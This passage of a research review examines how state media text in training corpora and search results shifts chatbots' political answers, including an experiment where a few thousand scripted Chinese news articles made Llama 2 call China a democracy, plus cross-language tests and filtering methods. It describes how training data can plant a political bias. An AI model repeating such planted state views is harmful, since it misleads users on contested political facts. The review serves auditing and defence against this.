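Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Other websites had copied the rest, so an audit by web address would miss nearly nine tenths of this text. WorldStateMedia's figures for small languages probably leave out copied text too. Its figure for Chinese is only 0.2 percent, although the two studies used different corpora and different definitions of state media.

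Outlets can also follow state media by repeating quotes, which are usually too short to reach the similarity threshold that Waight and colleagues used. In *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference of quotation propagation*, Schlessinger and colleagues (2025) estimate that, on average, Russian state-controlled media caused 24.2 percent of the cases in which another Russian outlet used a quote after they did. For Echo of Moscow, a radio station the paper uses as an example of an independent outlet, the figure was 24.7 percent.

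A match with state text doesn't prove that a page supports the government. A critic's page that quotes a long passage from a speech could match too. The method also needs a large archive of text known to come from the state, which hardly any small language has. A researcher could start with a state news agency's website and look for copies of its text elsewhere in the corpus.

### Completing a half-given phrase

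The second study tested whether commercial models, whose training corpora are secret, had seen such text. Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to select 1,000 phrases of 20 words each that were especially typical of state-coordinated text, and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. To allow for small differences, such as punctuation, they counted a continuation as memorised if its edit distance from the real one was below 0.4. Edit distance here is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to its length.

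The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a share at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. This is good evidence that the models saw the state phrases in training, because ten words of a stock political phrase are hard to guess by chance. The team also checked that the state phrases were not more predictable than the ordinary ones.

A model's ability to complete a state media phrase doesn't show how much state text it was trained on, or whether that text affected its opinions. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models in 2026 and found much higher rates, but larger models memorise more of everything, so the increase doesn't mean that developers had added more state media. The comparison with ordinary phrases is more informative, and models still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

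Auditors could ask a model to complete phrases from a state news agency in Khmer or Belarusian. They should include phrases that the agency first used after the model's training ended, to measure how often the model guesses correctly. If it completes 4 percent of the old phrases and 3 percent of the new ones, it has probably memorised very little. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, so a model that completes none of the phrases may still have been trained on the text.

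### Scripted news in Llama 2

The third study is the only one of the six that changed a model's training text. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, on similar topics and from the same years
- web pages from CulturaX without any matches to state-coordinated text

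The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and then tuned all the copies on the same English instructions. Each copy answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained without the extra Chinese text and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the copy's answer about half the time.

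After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model won nearly 80 percent of the comparisons. With 144 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 73 to 87 percent, so chance is not a plausible explanation. All three sets made the model more favourable, which suggests that part of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then web pages.

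Training on state news changed the answer to "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on web pages called China autocratic. The one trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. This is one example, and a percentage of wins doesn't measure how large the typical difference was. The team got similar results when it scored each answer separately and when it repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

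The effect also appeared in answers to questions in other languages. It was strongest in languages that share many written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese, though English answers changed too. Answers in a small language that shares its script and vocabulary with a larger neighbouring language might therefore reflect some of the views in the larger language's state media.

The experiment is also relevant to low-resource languages, because Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that Chinese was almost a low-resource language for it. The 6,400 state news documents the experiment used are fewer than the controlled pages FineWeb2 contains in Turkmen (about 12,400), Uyghur (17,300) or Khmer (92,000). But Llama 2 was trained on the state news after its original training, and the most recent training text tends to influence a model most. In commercial training, the same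 pages would be scattered among billions of others, which probably weakens their effect. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and don't claim that it imitates commercial training.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media text affects commercial models in a similar way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 in a preregistered study. Nine research assistants compared its Chinese and English answers to 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and the political system, and chose the more favourable one in each pair. To hide the original language, the team translated one answer so that both were in English or both in Chinese. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time. For 191 questions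 that were not about China, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance.

The team then used language models as judges to test more chatbots. Answers to Chinese questions were more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. For each company, the larger model had the larger gap. Correcting the results with a sample of human judgments changed them little. For some models, Chinese questions also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

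Researchers' own questions may be more pointed than the ones people normally ask, so the fifth study used 822 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models' answers were again more favourable to China in Chinese, so the difference can affect ordinary users. But in a separate analysis of political questions in the ChatGPT records, half were requests to write something, such as a school essay, and only 30 percent asked for opinions or information. Users who request an essay praising the party may not be misled by it.

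These studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing reports that every newer model in the replication still gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about China's leaders and institutions.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to other languages. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their official language's speakers, so that one country's media probably dominate the training text in that language. They asked models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press was, the more likely models were to favour its government in the national language. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the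 two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

In the replication with newer models, Messing found a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and how much more favourable the answers were than in English. With that sample size, the 95 percent confidence interval is about −0.80 to −0.94, so the relationship is clearly strong.

The sample includes several languages with little text, including Turkmen, Tajik and Haitian Creole. To be included, a language had to have official status, appear in Common Crawl and be one the chatbots could write reasonably well. Uyghur, Khmer, Belarusian and Swahili are not in the sample, so the result doesn't cover most of the languages where state media make up the largest share of the text.

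Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats its main phrases consistently, and uses a language that has little other text and is spoken mostly in one country. None of these conditions is specific to governments or news. In a smaller test on national vaccine schedules, the team found signs that health authorities can influence models too, which could benefit patients.

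### Other explanations for the pattern

The correlation between press freedom and chatbot answers could have causes other than state media. Most obviously, people who write publicly in Turkmen may praise the president because they mean it or because criticism is dangerous. A model could learn this praise from forum posts and company websites, even with no state media in its training text. In countries with a free press, competition between news outlets may also produce more negative coverage of the government.

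Waight and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models weren't just friendlier about all governments in those languages. It did appear when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, so unusually critical English answers can't be the only cause. Neither test separates the effect of state media from that of text written by patriotic or frightened citizens, because either kind of text would make answers more favourable to the speakers' own government.

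The Llama experiment helps to distinguish them, but only for Chinese. Ordinary Chinese web pages made the model somewhat more favourable to the government, and scripted news made it much more so. The ordinary pages came from a censored internet, so they may reflect state control too. If censorship had removed most criticism from the web in some language, removing all state media from the training text would not restore that criticism.

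Tuning is another possible cause. A company may put more work into balanced political answers in English than in Turkmen, or its tuning may teach a chatbot to match the views speakers of a language probably hold. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's region of origin affects its training text, languages and moderation rules, and that these influences are hard to separate without access to the model's development.

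Governments can also influence a chatbot through the company that makes it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) examines Chinese rules that require developers to restrict politically sensitive content. This may help to explain the results for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Messing compared nine newer models with each other in the same language and ranked them with a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each model a strength *θ*, such that the probability of model *i* being judged more favourable than model *j* is

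e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers in both Chinese and English. State media in the Chinese training text can't easily explain why its English answers were so favourable. Chinese rules for developers might, but those rules don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

The evidence that state media text can change a model's political answers is strong, and the evidence that commercial models have seen such text in Chinese is good. It is much less certain how much of the difference in answers between languages is due to state media, especially outside China.

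Researchers could now repeat the Llama experiment in a small language using text from WorldStateMedia. It has about 12,000 controlled and 16,000 independent pages in Amharic, and about 12,000 controlled and 26,000 independent pages in Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan. All four sets are larger than the 6,400 documents that were enough to change Llama 2. However, many of the independent pages may come from foreign broadcasters, in which case the experiment would compare foreign with domestic viewpoints as well as independent with controlled journalism. Adding articles from private local newspapers would help.

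### State media in web search

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a state's view even if that view was never in its training text. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in the languages of the countries that claim them. Four models from 2024 had to choose which country a territory belonged to. They answered without documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from WorldStateMedia.

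The team scored each answer by whether it agreed with Wikipedia. Its measure of bias compares agreement in the language of the country that controls the territory, *c*, with the average agreement in the other claimants' languages, *n*:

bias = (*c* − *n*) / *n*

If answers agree with Wikipedia 80 percent of the time in the first language and 40 percent in the others, the bias is 100 percent. The bias exceeded 100 percent for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, when each question came with English-language state media articles from the country whose language the question was in. Articles in the country's own language had less effect. Li and colleagues suggest that English articles for foreign readers may be more one-sided, or that models may adopt claims more readily from English text.

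Reading articles from all the claimants made the models' answers more consistent across languages, but these answers agreed least with Wikipedia. State media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. This is not surprising, since Wikipedia was also the standard for a correct answer. In the state media tests, the models read no other sources, while a real search would normally return some.

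*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) analysed citations in the answers that Perplexity, Gemini and GPT-4o gave to users' questions. It compared 2,961 citations of domestic news outlets in 16 countries, all in answers to questions asked in the national language. State-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State-controlled outlets made up 16.7 percent of citations when people asked in the national language and 6.0 percent when they asked in English.

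Russian and Chinese outlets account for most of this result, with 391 of the 426 citations of state media in the ten countries the paper lists.

| Country | Citations | Of state media | State media, relative to traffic | Commercial outlets, relative to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| China | 689 | 158 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 3.46 | 0.57 |
| Brazil | 258 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
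| Hungary | 55 | 0 | 0 | 1.51 |

In Russia, chatbots cited state media less often than its traffic would predict, and they cited commercial outlets even less relative to traffic. Most other countries had too few citations to support a conclusion. In Ukraine, for example, state media had so little traffic that a single citation was 87 times the expected number.

People chose their own questions, so Russian speakers may have asked about different subjects from English speakers. For instance, a state news agency may be the best source on a new Russian law. A larger dataset based on English questions showed no preference for state-controlled outlets. Carragher and Carley treat the findings about AI as hypotheses for further research. None of the ten listed countries has a low-resource language as its main language. In such a language, a search engine may find only a few news sites, and a chatbot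 would then cite the state broadcaster because there was little else.

### Filtering out propaganda

Developers can remove state media before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did so for a model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde first used blocklists of websites that spread propaganda, many of which European authorities have banned. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strong anti-Western sentiment.

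The team then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They removed topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which cut about 5 percent of the documents.

There are good reasons for such a filter. A model that serves Latvians and Ukrainians should not repeat Russian state propaganda about the war, and evidence from Llama 2 suggests that a few thousand articles can affect a model's answers. Blocklists alone would also miss copies on other websites, which made up most of the state-coordinated text in the Chinese corpus.

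But the second filter removes text by subject, whatever opinion it expresses. An exiled Russian journalist who reports on war crimes uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster that denies them. A gay man in Moscow who writes about his life would match the same keywords as a politician who attacks him. After filtering, the model learns about the war less from Russian speakers and more from text in other languages. The team might defend that choice, but it is political, and so is the choice of which countries' propaganda to remove. The team applied the topic filter only to Russian. Leaving everything in would not be neutral either, because the corpus would favour whichever government publishes the most.

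The team could audit this filter by having Russian speakers with different political views label a few hundred of the removed documents, then publishing the share that was propaganda. The paper tests the base model on grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, but none of those benchmarks measures whether the filter changed the model's political answers.

Filtering by outlet can remove a significant share of the text available in a small language. Removing all controlled outlets from FineWeb2 would delete about 10 percent of the Uyghur pages and 6 percent of the Khmer ones, including harmless articles on subjects like beekeeping. A developer could instead limit how often state media pages appear in training, or add independent text where any exists. Before doing either, the developer has to check what the labels mean. If the controlled Uyghur pages include those from Radio Free Asia, a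 filter based on the 2025 labels would delete reports about the detention camps along with the Chinese government's denials.
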